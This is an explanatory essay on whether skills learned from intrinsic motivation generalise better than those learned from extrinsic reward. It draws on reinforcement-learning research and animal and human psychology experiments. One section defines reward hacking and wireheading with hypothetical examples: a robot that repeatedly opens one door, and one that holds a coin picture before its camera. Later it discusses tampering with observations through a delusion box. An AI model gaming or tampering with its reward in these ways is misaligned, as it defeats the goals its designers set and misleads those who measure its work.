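# Why skills learned from intrinsic motivation tend to generalise better than skills learned from extrinsic reward alone

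## The claim, its terms and the argument for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it to make programs that play backgammon and Atari games. In most of that work, the reward measures success at one task chosen before training. In research on intrinsic motivation, a term borrowed from psychology, the agent instead earns reward for events in its own learning, such as making a surprising observation or visiting a place it has rarely seen.

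Researchers who use intrinsic motivation often expect skills learned with no task in view to serve more tasks later. In *ELSIM*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2020) built an agent on that expectation. It learns a tree of skills without any task's reward, and they report that those skills made transfer easier in simulated bodies. The same reasoning also suggests a safety benefit, because an agent that trains without outside reward has no such reward to gain by cheating.

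### Rewards, policies and returns

In a simple example, a robot starts each run at the entrance to a corridor with five rooms, one of which holds a coin. The state describes the situation at a given moment, here the robot's position, and the actions are the moves it can make. After each action, the robot is in a new state and receives a number called the reward, which is 1 if it has just entered the room with the coin and 0 otherwise. Each run is called an episode and ends when the robot reaches the coin or time runs out.

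A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. Learning consists of adjusting the policy so that the return goes up, where the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

If γ is 0.9, a coin whose reward arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. A later reward would add less, so the robot gets a higher return by taking the shorter route. A robot that has never found the coin has nothing to learn from, because every reward it has received is zero. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that much of the field's effort goes into tasks where a non-zero reward comes only after a long string of actions.

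The coin is an extrinsic reward, meaning that it scores success at a task set from outside the agent. In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Barto, Singh and Chentanez complained that engineers using such rewards in effect build a new motivational system by hand for each problem. For backgammon, they write a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and for the next problem they write a different one.

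An intrinsic reward is one that a program computes from the agent's own learning, predictions, coverage of states or confidence, with no reference to a task. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, draw the line in nearly the same place: they call a reward extrinsic if it is specific to one problem and intrinsic if its designer meant it to help with a wide class of problems. (Barto later doubted that any sharp line exists.)

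One formula for intrinsic reward gives the agent 1/√N for entering a state, such as an empty room, where N is the number of times it has been there. The reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Another formula has the agent predict the next state and gives a reward equal to the squared difference between the prediction and what happened. Both rewards depend on the agent's history. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) treats this as part of the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward, since an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment and does not depend on what the agent has already experienced there. A coin, for example, gives a reward of 1 every time.

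Designers can combine intrinsic and extrinsic reward in a total reward r = αr_int + βr_ext. Barto and Şimşek warn that this changes the problem, because the agent may pursue its intrinsic reward at the expense of the task. As one remedy, they suggest separating training into a developmental phase with only intrinsic reward and a mature phase with only extrinsic reward. They call a strict separation unrealistic, but the corridor example below uses it because it is the clearest setting for examining the claim.

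### Intrinsic and internal

Whether a motive is intrinsic depends on why the agent acts, not on whether the signal comes from inside the agent. Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate this in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* with three children doing their homework. One works to avoid punishment by his parents, so his motive is external and extrinsic. Another works because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of. His motive is internal but still extrinsic, because he does the homework for the sake of something else. Only the third child, who does his mathematics because he enjoys it, has an intrinsic motive.

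Hunger is the standard example of a motivation that is internal but extrinsic. It arises inside the body, but Aubret and colleagues class it as extrinsic because the animal is after food. The same applies to a robot that earns reward for keeping its battery charged. Oudeyer and Kaplan offer a test for such cases. A reward is not intrinsic if its formula depends on what a sensor channel represents, such as energy or temperature. A reward for *surprising* battery readings would count as intrinsic, because the same formula would work on any other stream of numbers.

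Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation can't be distinguished by where the reward signal originates. In Barto's account, all reward signals are internal because the critic, the component that issues them, is in the animal's nervous system, even when the cause is external, such as a pat on the head.

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, adds that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ in timing. Food helps an animal when it eats, whereas knowledge gained from exploring a strange object helps later, if at all, when the animal needs it. Hunger also comes back, but curiosity about a particular fact tends to disappear for good once the animal has learned it. The delay makes the value of an intrinsic reward hard to measure, because what the agent has learned is not yet useful when it receives the reward.

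### Skills and two kinds of transfer

A skill is a learned behaviour that the agent can reuse as a unit in a later task. The usual formal version is the option, which Barto and colleagues compare to a subroutine. An option has a policy, a set of states in which it can start, and a condition for stopping. "Go to room 4" is an option in the corridor. Its policy responds to the situation as it unfolds, so a robot still arrives if somebody nudges it off course, which a memorised sequence of moves would not guarantee. Another common notation writes the skill as a policy π(a | s, g), where the choice of action a depends on the state s and the goal g.

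Skills shorten the search for reward. Aubret and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a star and already has the skill "go to the far right". It can reach the star with a single exploratory decision, while an agent without skills must find the whole sequence of small moves. If the star is then moved, the first agent can still use that skill and may end up nearer the new position, while the agent without skills has to learn a new policy from scratch.

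Transfer to a new reward means that the agent uses what it learned for a different goal in the same environment. Transfer to a new environment means that it uses what it learned in a level, place or domain it did not meet in training. In the corridor, moving the coin from room 4 to room 2 tests transfer to a new reward, and carrying the robot to another building tests transfer to a new environment. The two are easy to confuse because people say "generalises" for both. But "go to room 4" is a rule about positions in this corridor. Those positions may lead nowhere in another building, so whatever carries over must be something else, such as a way of recognising doors. Researchers measure transfer to a new environment with the generalisation gap, which is the difference between an agent's score on its training environments and its score on unseen ones.

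Another source of confusion is that a reward formula can work in new environments when the skills it produces do not. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe intrinsic motivation as easy to generalise across environments because it needs no expert supervision. This is true of the formula. A program can count a robot's visits to rooms in any building, but the robot still has to learn the new rooms. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) reports an experiment in which a program learned an intrinsic reward over the lifetimes of many agents. The reward still worked for agents with a different set of actions or a different learning algorithm, while methods that transferred the policy failed under the same changes. This is good evidence that rewards can transfer, but it is little evidence about whether skills do.

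### Reward hacking and wireheading

Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. If the designer of the corridor rewards the robot for every door it opens, hoping to encourage exploration, the robot may repeatedly open and close one door instead. Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent acts on the reward signal, its source or the inputs a program uses to compute it. A robot rewarded when its camera detects a coin would be wireheading if it held a picture of a coin in front of the lens. The word alludes to wires in the brain. Barto cites work from 1954 in which animals worked enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain even when they lacked nothing.

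### The argument in four steps

The case for intrinsic reward, with the safety benefit included, runs as follows.

1. A policy trained on one reward keeps only what that reward needed.
2. An intrinsic reward refers to no task.
3. The skills it produces therefore cover more of the environment, and later tasks can draw on them.
4. With no outside reward in training, there is no outside reward channel to seize.

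Much of this comes from the psychologist Robert White, who in 1959 described competence as an animal's general ability to deal with its surroundings. Barto applies the idea to machines, arguing that an agent with a broad set of reusable skills can build solutions from them instead of starting from elementary moves every time.

In the corridor, it is plausible that reward-trained policies are narrow. If the coin has always been in room 4, nothing in the training signal distinguishes room 2 from a blank wall. In the 2019 survey, Aubret and colleagues call behaviours learned from task reward hardly reusable, and give the example of an agent that learned to grasp a round object and cannot grasp a square one. They present this as a known shortcoming of the field and do not test it. It would count against the premise if an agent trained with the coin in one place learned to find a moved coin much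 faster than a fresh agent, or if its network contained a usable map of rooms it had never needed. The premise also concerns agents trained on only one reward. A courier robot rewarded for taking each parcel to the room on the label will learn all five rooms, even though its reward is entirely extrinsic. So anyone comparing the two kinds of reward has to state how many tasks the extrinsically rewarded agent trained on. If it trained on only one, the intrinsically rewarded agent may do better only because its training was more varied.

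An intrinsic reward by definition refers to no task, but its designer still decides what to count. A robot rewarded for reaching new positions will learn to reach places, but it may never learn to work a light switch, because flipping a switch leaves the robot's position unchanged. The premise would do little to support the claim if intrinsic rewards worked only after somebody had tuned them to the tasks that came next. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* offers mixed evidence on this point. Something like curiosity emerged in the learned rewards, which is encouraging, but it emerged when it was effective for the training tasks, which had themselves shaped the reward.

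Intrinsic reward produces useful skills only if the agent retains skills from its exploration and later tasks call for them. An agent may explore its whole environment without retaining any skill it can reuse. Aubret and colleagues point out that researchers mostly use rewards for surprise and novelty "flat", with no layer of skills on top, and that this mainly helps exploration. As these rewards fade, the final policy may not be good at anything in particular. Alternatively, the agent may retain many skills that no later task requires. Barto and colleagues accept this. They expect later learning to sort the useful skills from the rest, so an intrinsic reward only has to do a reasonable job of finding candidates, and whether it does is an empirical question.

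Baldassarre describes a suitable test with two phases. In the first, the agent practises without any task, and in the second it must solve tasks it has not seen. The REAL competition used this design with a simulated arm, gripper and camera. The robot first played freely with some objects, without goals or rewards, and the organisers then asked it to recreate particular arrangements of them. The claim would be weakened if agents with such practice did no better in the second phase than agents without it. Since extra experience of any kind might help, a stricter control would give the comparison agents the same number of practice episodes with a variety of extrinsic rewards. Barto adds that performance has to be measured over a whole collection of tasks, not just one.

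The step about seizing the reward channel is nearly a tautology, and it supports only a narrow claim of safety. The robot cannot forge a coin signal during reward-free practice because it receives none. It still receives a reward that a program computes from its observations, so a robot that can tamper with its observations can tamper with that reward too. The pure case is the delusion box, an imagined device for rewriting one's own observations. If an intrinsically rewarded agent drove its signal up while learning nothing, that would count against any broader claim of safety. The protection also ends when practice does, because the robot must then read an outside reward to find out which room holds the coin, and this gives it a channel to seize.

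### What breadth costs in a five-room corridor

The numbers in this corridor example are invented. A robot that learns from the coin alone needs 20 episodes to learn the way to a room. Each time it has learned the way, somebody moves the coin without telling the robot where, and this counts as a new goal.

Agent A learns each goal from scratch using the extrinsic reward, which takes 20 episodes each time and overwrites its old policy. Agent B first trains without a coin. It sets itself each room in turn as a goal, gets an intrinsic reward for reaching it, and has five skills after 5 × 20 = 100 episodes. When the coin appears, B tries its skills one after another until one yields the extrinsic reward, which takes at most 5 trials.

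| Goals so far | Agent A, total episodes | Agent B, total episodes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 105 |
| 3 | 60 | 115 |
| 6 | 120 | 130 |
| 7 | 140 | 135 |
| 20 | 400 | 200 |

After n goals, A has used 20n episodes and B at most 100 + 5n. B's total is lower once 15n exceeds 100, which first happens at the seventh goal. If the coin is equally likely to be in any room, B needs 3 trials per goal on average, and its expected total is lower from the sixth goal. For a single goal, B's broad training means it uses up to 85 more episodes than A, but for twenty goals B uses at most half as many. Whether the broad training is better therefore depends on how many tasks will follow.

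The comparison also depends on whether practice episodes are counted. An experimenter who left them out would report that B needs 5 episodes per goal and A needs 20, which puts B ahead from the first coin. Leaving them out is fair if practice uses few resources, as it may in a simulator, but misleading if every episode adds wear to a real robot.

A longer corridor reduces B's advantage. With ten rooms, practice takes 200 episodes at the same 20 per room, and each search for the coin takes up to 10 trials, so in the worst case B pulls ahead only at the twenty-first goal. With twenty rooms, trying every skill can take as long as learning from scratch, so B is no longer guaranteed to pull ahead. A large stock of skills is therefore useful only if the agent also has some way to guess which one to try.

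The example is also unfair to A, and real experiments can be unfair in the same way. Suppose A saved each policy before moving on. Once the coin had visited all five rooms, A would have learned the same five skills as B in roughly the same number of episodes, and would have collected coins along the way. Extrinsic reward allows this, and Aubret and colleagues mention several projects in which agents learned skills from extrinsic rewards. B would still be better prepared for rooms where no coin has yet appeared. If the first six coins all turn up in rooms 1 and 2 and the seventh in room 5, A has to learn the way to room 5, which B learned before the first coin appeared.

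These totals assume that the corridor stays the same. In a building with the rooms in different places, B's five skills may lead it to the wrong doors, and it could need another 100 episodes of practice before it had skills that helped with the next task.

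## 1929 to 1999: learning without reward in animals and people

Psychologists ran something close to the corridor comparison with live animals long before engineers ran it with programs. In the 1920s many American psychologists were behaviourists, who explained learning by rewards. In their view, a rat learns a turn in a maze because food follows it. Experiments that left out the food gave results that were hard to reconcile with this view, and the claim about intrinsic motivation grew partly out of those experiments.

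### Rats that learned a maze without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time. Another group found none for the first six days and ate later in the home cage. These rats kept making wrong turns during that time. On the seventh day they found food in the maze, and within a day or so they made about as few errors as the rats that had found it there from the start.

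Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published a similar experiment in 1930, using a maze of 14 units. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* describes three groups of hungry rats: one always found food, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. The rats that never found food improved somewhat. Those that found it from day 11 soon caught up with the rats that had always found it, then outperformed them. Ormrod (2008) draws the usual conclusion that these rats must have been learning just as much during the ten days without food, although their behaviour did not show it. Tolman called this latent learning, and proposed that reward affects whether an animal performs what it has learned, not whether it learns.

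The rats learned a maze when it held no food and used what they knew once it did, which is transfer to a new reward. So an animal can learn a place without a reward for the task it will later face there. These comparisons don't show that reward makes learning narrow, because nobody moved the food. The rats that found food from the first day only had to keep running to the same box, and they did that well. The small lead of the late-rewarded rats is also weak evidence, because Tolman and Honzik compared two groups from one study with one group from another. Being let out of the maze may also have been a reward for the "unrewarded" rats.

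In 1948 Tolman distinguished a strip map, which holds little more than one path from the start to the food, from a comprehensive map, which covers a wider part of the surroundings. Both work equally well until something changes. If the rat starts from a different place or finds its usual route blocked, the comprehensive map still lets it choose a sensible way. Tolman suspected that too many repetitions of one path, or too strong a motive, would leave an animal with a strip map. This is close to the first step of the argument for intrinsic reward, but the causes he suspected were repetition and the strength of the motive, not extrinsic reward itself. A mildly hungry rat that had found food in many places might therefore still have a very good map.

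The unfed rats may have learned the maze's layout incidentally, just by being in it. Wang and Hayden (2020), in *Latent learning, cognitive maps, and curiosity*, propose instead that curiosity exists to motivate latent learning, and that animals are under evolved pressure to seek information. On their account, Blodgett's rats had an intrinsic reward all along. The maze results are consistent with both explanations, so they are stronger evidence that rats learn without food than that rats learn from intrinsic reward.

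### Puzzles, play and competence

Harry Harlow's monkeys are a clearer case of animals doing something for its own sake. In work published in 1950, Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles made of fastenings such as pins, hooks and hasps. The monkeys took them apart repeatedly and got better at it, though they received no food for succeeding. Five years later, Kish reported that animals would learn a response when its only effect was that a light suddenly came on. Baldassarre cites this result alongside Harlow's as one that behaviourist theory struggled to explain.

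The theory was Clark Hull's, which traced motivation to drives tied to biological needs for food, water, sex and escape from harm. Barto and colleagues point to experiments in which exploration and manipulation were rewarding without having been associated with food. These experiments counter a possible defence of Hull, that exploring had become rewarding because it had led the animal to food in the past, much as a bell becomes rewarding to a dog that hears it before every meal.

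Robert White reviewed this evidence in 1959 and argued that when animals explore, handle things and play while needing nothing, the behaviour serves to build competence. Baldassarre singles out another part of White's idea, called effectance, which is that an animal is motivated by managing to have an effect on the world.

White's argument is plausible, but he supported it with a review and did not test whether play builds broad competence. Harlow's monkeys got better at the puzzle they had been playing with. Testing for broad competence would require giving players and non-players a new problem, and preferably including a group that had practised just as long for food.

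### Whether interest lasts after the reward stops

From about 1970 psychologists turned to studying people, and much of what they wrote confuses persistence, which is whether someone continues an activity after the reward stops, with transfer of the skill. Evidence of one isn't evidence of the other, since a child who gives up drawing may still be able to draw as well as ever.

The famous experiments measured persistence. In 1971 Edward Deci reported on 24 students who worked on block puzzles in three sessions. In the middle session, half of them earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and an observer timed how long the students kept playing with the blocks when they were free to do something else. Students who had been paid played for about 50 seconds less in the last session than in the first, while those who were never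 paid played for about 28 seconds more. The difference between the groups was statistically weak, with twelve students in each.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett got a clearer result in 1973 from nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some drew in order to win a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon, some got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, the children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9% of their free play drawing, against 18% for those surprised with one and 17% for those with no award. The certificate alone can't explain this, since the surprised children got one too, but only the first group had drawn in order to get it.

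Psychologists call this the undermining effect, and they have argued about its size ever since. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that reward does not reduce intrinsic motivation overall. They found that praise increased it, and that the only harm, which they called minimal, came from tangible rewards that people expected and received just for doing the task.

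Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan answered in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. Compared with no reward, rewards for taking part lowered the amount of the activity people chose to do afterwards by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Praise raised it by 0.33. Unexpected rewards, and rewards that did not depend on doing the task, had no reliable effect. Rewards for taking part lowered people's self-reported interest by only 0.15, and rewards for finishing by 0.17.

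The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that praise helps, and that a reward people expect just for taking part does some harm. Much of the remaining dispute is about which experiments to pool. Deci and his colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. This seems a fair complaint, because a reward can't reduce interest that a person never had. For tasks that people enjoy, the 1999 analysis is probably the better guide to what they choose to do in their free time, but it provides little evidence about whether they can do anything new.

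John Condry's 1977 review, *Enemies of exploration*, deals more directly with skill. In the experiments he collected, people working for a reward chose easier problems and used the available information less efficiently. They produced more work, but it contained more errors and was more stereotyped. Most of these findings describe behaviour while a reward is on offer, when choosing an easy problem may simply be a sensible way to earn it, so they don't show whether the habit lasts after the reward ends.

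### Whether the skill carries over

Schwartz (1982), in *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, tested this directly, in seven experiments with 115 undergraduates. The students had two keys and earned a reward whenever they pressed each key four times, in any order. The number of such orders is

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70,

and all 70 earned the reward. A student could have used a different sequence every time and lost nothing. Instead, the students settled into stereotyped sequences. When Schwartz rewarded only some of the 70, they settled on sequences from that smaller set. When he stopped the rewards altogether, their sequences became more varied again, so they had not lost the ability to vary.

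The students who learned under this reward resemble a robot that has found one of several equally short routes to the coin. The reward doesn't discourage the other routes, but it gives the robot no incentive to try them.

Schwartz then changed the task by telling students to find the rule that determined which sequences earned a reward. These students' responses did not become stereotyped, even though rewards were still available. But students who had first spent time earning rewards for successful sequences were worse at discovering rules afterwards. A final experiment found this disadvantage whether or not rewards were still available during rule discovery, which rules out the explanation that these students were busy collecting rewards when they should have been thinking.

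Such a handicap could arise because finding a rule requires trying sequences that may fail, and a person who repeats a sequence that works learns only that it works. Schwartz suggested that reward creates functional units of behaviour by encouraging people to repeat what has succeeded before. These units closely resemble skills in the sense used for agents. If so, reward can produce skills, and the problem is that people repeat one of them when the next task calls for variety.

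*The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior* (Schwartz, 1988) reports four experiments in which a history of reward again harmed later performance, this time on tasks substantially different from the training task. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim, and it would be the strongest in the psychological literature covered here if it were undisputed.

Schwartz's results are disputed. Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990) also trained people on sequences of two keys and then asked them to discover rules, but added a comparison to separate the effects of reward and practice. In one group, reward depended on what people pressed; in another it did not; and a third group had no training. The two trained groups became equally stereotyped, and all three groups solved the same number of rule problems in the same number of trials. This suggests that repetition may cause stereotypy even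 when reward doesn't depend on success, and that stereotypy need not harm later problem solving. The two procedures differed, so Schwartz's results can't be dismissed, but they are a weak basis for broader conclusions because the effect disappeared under the most relevant control.

Work with pigeons shows a similar split. In *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, Schwartz found that each of 12 birds came to rely on one sequence out of the 70 that earned food. In a follow-up, *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement*, Schwartz (1982) rewarded a pigeon only when its sequence differed from its previous one. No bird used more than a few sequences or collected more than half of the available rewards. Undergraduates met a similar requirement, but they varied their sequences no more than they had to.

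But other experimenters have kept behaviour varied by making reward depend directly on variety. Some of them found that rats trained this way learned difficult new sequences more easily, though studies with people have not shown this advantage. So an extrinsic reward can sometimes produce breadth, at least in rats, if it is given for breadth. The courier robot was an invented example of this.

### Unrewarded practice in later experiments

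The best recent test of practice without reward is *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025), in which mice ran on a ball through virtual corridors with pictures of textures such as leaves or bricks on the walls. The mice eventually had to lick for water in one corridor and ignore the other. Eleven mice first spent ten days running through their two corridors with no water. Seven spent the ten days in corridors with plain gratings on the walls, and five had no such practice. All 23 then trained with water for five days, and on the first day the water came automatically.

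The mice that had already seen the textures generally learned much faster. On the first day they had to lick to get water, they could tell the corridors apart, while the other two groups could not. One mouse that had seen the textures stopped licking in the wrong corridor after about ten trials. The mice in the gratings group had just as much experience of running in virtual corridors, so the advantage must have come from familiarity with the particular textures. By the fifth day, however, all three groups did well.

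This is the two-phase design that Baldassarre recommends, and unrewarded practice made the mice faster on a task that used the same textures. As in Blodgett's maze experiment, nobody tested the animals in an unfamiliar place. The experiment also had no group that practised in the same corridors for a different reward, so we can't tell whether the absence of reward helped.

Brain recordings from other mice in the same study suggest that it may not matter much. Zhong and colleagues recorded up to about 90,000 neurons at a time and found that most of the changes that came with learning the task also appeared in mice that saw the same corridors without reward. Only the rewarded mice had a signal that predicted reward, in the anterior visual areas. So reward seems to have added this signal without narrowing the other changes, although the rewarded task required the mice to tell these same textures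 apart.

Exposure to sounds has a similar benefit. In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, mice learned to sort sounds faster if they had also heard them passively, either before training or between sessions. Passive listening differs from curiosity, though, because the mice did not seek out the sounds.

Experiments with freely moving mice study exploration more directly. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues let mice roam a maze, where the mice made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. After only ten rewards, they could make correct ten-bit choices, equivalent to picking the right option out of 1,024. They learned about a thousand times faster than mice do in standard two-choice experiments. But those experiments differ from a labyrinth in almost every respect,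 so exploration can't explain the whole difference in speed.

*Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* compares 14 individual mice, which took between 3 and 18 days to master a maze. Those that explored more at the start took fewer days, and they also tended to perform better later, when barriers forced a detour. This result is more relevant than most because the barriers made a real, if small, change to the environment. It is only a correlation, though, and the mice that explored more may have been better learners to begin with.

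Evidence about people is thinner. *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans* reports that nobody had directly tested how curiosity affects the way people explore a space and what they remember of it. It links curiosity to both in people who received no outside reward. Better mental maps of a place should help people with new goals there.

### From animals to a reward function

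The undermining effect has no obvious counterpart in a simple learning program. Suppose an agent gets a bonus for visiting new rooms as well as a reward for finding a coin. Removing the coin does not change how the bonus is calculated. The agent may need time to change its habits, but it has not come to see exploration as something to do only for a reward. In the drawing experiment, children who expected the certificate lost interest, while children who got the same certificate as a surprise did not. A program that only adjusts its policy after each reward would learn the same thing in both cases, provided that the same actions had earned the same reward.

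Stereotypy carries over to programs much better, because it requires only a learner that repeats what has worked and a reward that is the same for many ways of succeeding. Most reinforcement learning has both. Schwartz's experiments are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about programs, such as that a different instruction or a more varied reward would prevent the narrowing. Steele and colleagues' work shows why any test of these hypotheses needs a comparison group with the same amount of practice.

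Rats explore a maze without reward because they have an evolved tendency to explore. That behaviour is hard to imitate in a program because an engineer has to write the motive as a formula, and psychologists have proposed many candidates without agreeing on one. Daniel Berlyne, whose work on curiosity Barto and colleagues drew on, suggested novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, and thought moderate novelty was the most rewarding.

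How an artificial agent explores depends on the formula for its intrinsic reward. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards in many artificial environments. Rewarding an agent for how much each observation changed its model of the world was usually best for discovering every state and for learning an accurate model. Rewarding it for visiting rarely seen states was usually best for spreading its visits evenly. How the six compared depended heavily on the environment and the goal of exploration, but a combination of those two rewards came close to the best result throughout and also did well at collecting extrinsic reward. Blodgett could simply leave food out of the maze because rats have their own motivation to explore. A program has to be given a particular intrinsic reward, and results for one formula may not hold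 for another.

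## 1991 to 2011: the first machines rewarded for learning

Before intrinsic reward was introduced, some programs already had rules for what is interesting. Barto mentions AM, Douglas Lenat's 1976 program for discovering mathematics, which used hand-written rules of this kind to direct its search. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought intrinsic reward into reinforcement learning in the early 1990s, pointing out that curiosity needs no separate learning system. A program whose reward depends on what it has yet to learn will look for things to learn, just as it would look for coins if it were rewarded for collecting them.

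### Rewarding errors, then rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's agents had a predictor, a component that guesses what the agent will observe next. He first proposed using the predictor's error as the reward. In its simplest form,

r = (observation − prediction)².

The agent receives the most reward for events that its predictor gets wrong. It repeats them, the predictor learns from the repetitions, and the reward fades, so the agent moves on. This works as long as the agent can learn to predict everything it meets.

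Rewarding an agent for prediction error goes wrong with chance events. Suppose the agent can toss a coin, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. The reward never fades, so an agent with nothing more surprising to do would keep tossing the coin forever. This is the noisy-TV problem, which experimenters later tested in simulated environments.

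Schmidhuber therefore moved to rewarding improvement:

r = E_before − E_after,

where E is the predictor's error on a kind of event, before and after it has learned from the latest observation. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, stress that such an agent earns reward for improving its predictions and not for making correct ones. If correct predictions earned reward, the agent could do very well by staring at a blank wall.

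Take a light switch that always works, and a predictor that starts at 0.5 and moves halfway to the truth after each press. Its squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 and then to about 0.02. The rewards for improvement are about 0.19 and 0.05, and they keep shrinking. Added together they come to

(E₁ − E₂) + (E₂ − E₃) + … + (Eₙ₋₁ − Eₙ) = E₁ − Eₙ,

which can't exceed the initial 0.25. So anything the agent can learn offers a limited amount of reward. The coin offers none once the predictor has settled on 0.5, because the expected error no longer changes.

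Improvement is harder to measure than error, since a single lucky guess looks like progress. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan dealt with this by using averages. Their reward, called learning progress, is

r = (average error over an earlier stretch) − (average error over the latest stretch).

If the average error was 0.20 over twenty earlier attempts and 0.12 over the latest twenty, the reward is 0.08. The attempts also have to be comparable, because a robot that turns from a busy street to face a wall will make fewer errors without having learned anything. Oudeyer and Kaplan, working with Verena Hafner, therefore had the program sort situations into regions and measure progress separately in each. The robot then spends its time where its errors are falling, and avoids what it has already mastered or can't yet learn.

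Animals similarly move towards harder material. Barto describes a 1957 experiment in which Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-eight runway. As a rat ran, the stripes on one loop kept its view roughly constant, while those on the other changed it. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop later spent most of their time in the more complex one, and the opposite change was rare. To explain this, Dember and Earl proposed that animals prefer things slightly more complex than they are used to.

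All these formulas reward improvements to a predictor, but a skill requires more than good predictions. Barto sees a real disagreement here with Schmidhuber, who holds that the sole purpose of intrinsic motivation is to learn an accurate model of the world. Barto thinks prediction is useful only because it helps with control. For example, people can't control the weather, but they can use a forecast to decide whether to cancel a picnic. Schmidhuber would answer that control results from trying to predict better. On either view, an agent that can predict what a light switch does still needs a policy for reaching the switch.

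### A playroom with a toy monkey

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) described an agent that earned reward for surprise and built a skill for each surprising event. The agent acted in a small simulated playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks and a toy monkey. It could move its eye one square or to a random object, and it could move its hand or a marker to the square the eye was on. When its eye and hand were on the same object, it could also use the object, for instance by flicking the switch or kicking the ball towards the marker.

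The objects affected one another. A ball kicked into the bell made it ring. Pressing the blue block started music and pressing the red one stopped it, but both blocks looked grey unless the light was on. The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the music was on and the light was off. Making it cry out took 14 steps from a dark, silent room. The agent had to turn on the light, find and press the blue block, turn the light off again, put the marker on the bell and kick the ball.

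The experimenters decided in advance which events were salient, meaning worth learning to cause, and chose changes in light and sound.

1. The agent acts at random until it happens to cause a salient event, such as the light coming on. The program then creates an option for that event. The option's start condition covers the state just before the event and gradually expands to states that lead there. Its policy is still untrained, and its stopping rule is that the event has occurred.
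2. The program also begins a model of the option, which estimates where the option will end from each state.
3. Whenever the event occurs, the agent receives an intrinsic reward r = τ[1 − P]. P is roughly the probability that the model had given to this outcome, and τ is a constant that sets the size of the reward.
4. The reward leads the agent to cause the event again. Practice improves the policy and the model, so P rises and the reward fades.
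5. The agent can choose the option as if it were a single action, including as part of a later option.

With τ set to 1, the reward for an event is 0.9 when P is 0.1 and 0.1 when P is 0.9. If the event later occurs in an unfamiliar situation, P is low and the reward is high again. Singh and colleagues modelled this on the brain's dopamine cells, whose response to a new stimulus weakens as it becomes familiar.

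This rewards prediction error, so it shares the weakness that the coin illustrates. The playroom hardly tested that weakness, because block movements were not on the list of salient events, even though a block jumped to a random neighbouring square when the agent pushed it. In a later version of the experiment, Barto and Şimşek also tried rewarding changes in the option's model, which is closer to rewarding improvement.

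The intrinsic reward affected only which goals the agent practised and for how long. Each option's own policy learned, without that reward, to bring about a particular event. "Turn on the light" was therefore a skill fitted to a goal, just as "go to room 4" was in the corridor. This matters for the argument that intrinsically motivated skills are broad because nobody fitted them to a task. Each skill in the playroom was narrow, and any breadth came from having several.

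The agent learned to work the light early, but learned to make the monkey cry much later. It kept flicking the switch after the reward for doing so had faded, because it needed the light to find the blue block. Once it had the simpler skills, it learned to make the monkey cry after only a few intrinsic rewards for it. The learning curves cover 25 million actions, which is a lot of practice for such a small world.

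Singh and colleagues then compared two agents on a task whose extrinsic reward came only when the monkey cried out. Both started with no knowledge, but one also received intrinsic reward and could use the skills it learned that way. The researchers plotted the number of steps between cries over about 600 cries. The curves, averaged over 100 repetitions, showed a clear advantage for the agent with intrinsic reward, though the paper does not quantify it. The extrinsic reward was available from the beginning, so the step counts included the time this agent spent practising.

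The advantage probably came from having fewer sequences to search. Roughly, with ten possible actions at each step, there are 10¹⁴ sequences of 14 steps. An agent that already has the skills needs only four decisions: light on, music on, light off, ring the bell. With 15 choices for each decision, there are 15⁴ = 50,625 sequences. The real gap is smaller, because many different sequences make the monkey cry and the music keeps playing while the agent tries other actions.

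This is good evidence that intrinsic reward can make one difficult task much easier to learn. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because the agent did not face a new task after it had finished learning its skills. Singh and colleagues wrote that such skills help with a wide variety of tasks, but they tested only one. The agent without intrinsic reward also had no stock of skills, so the comparison changed two things at once.

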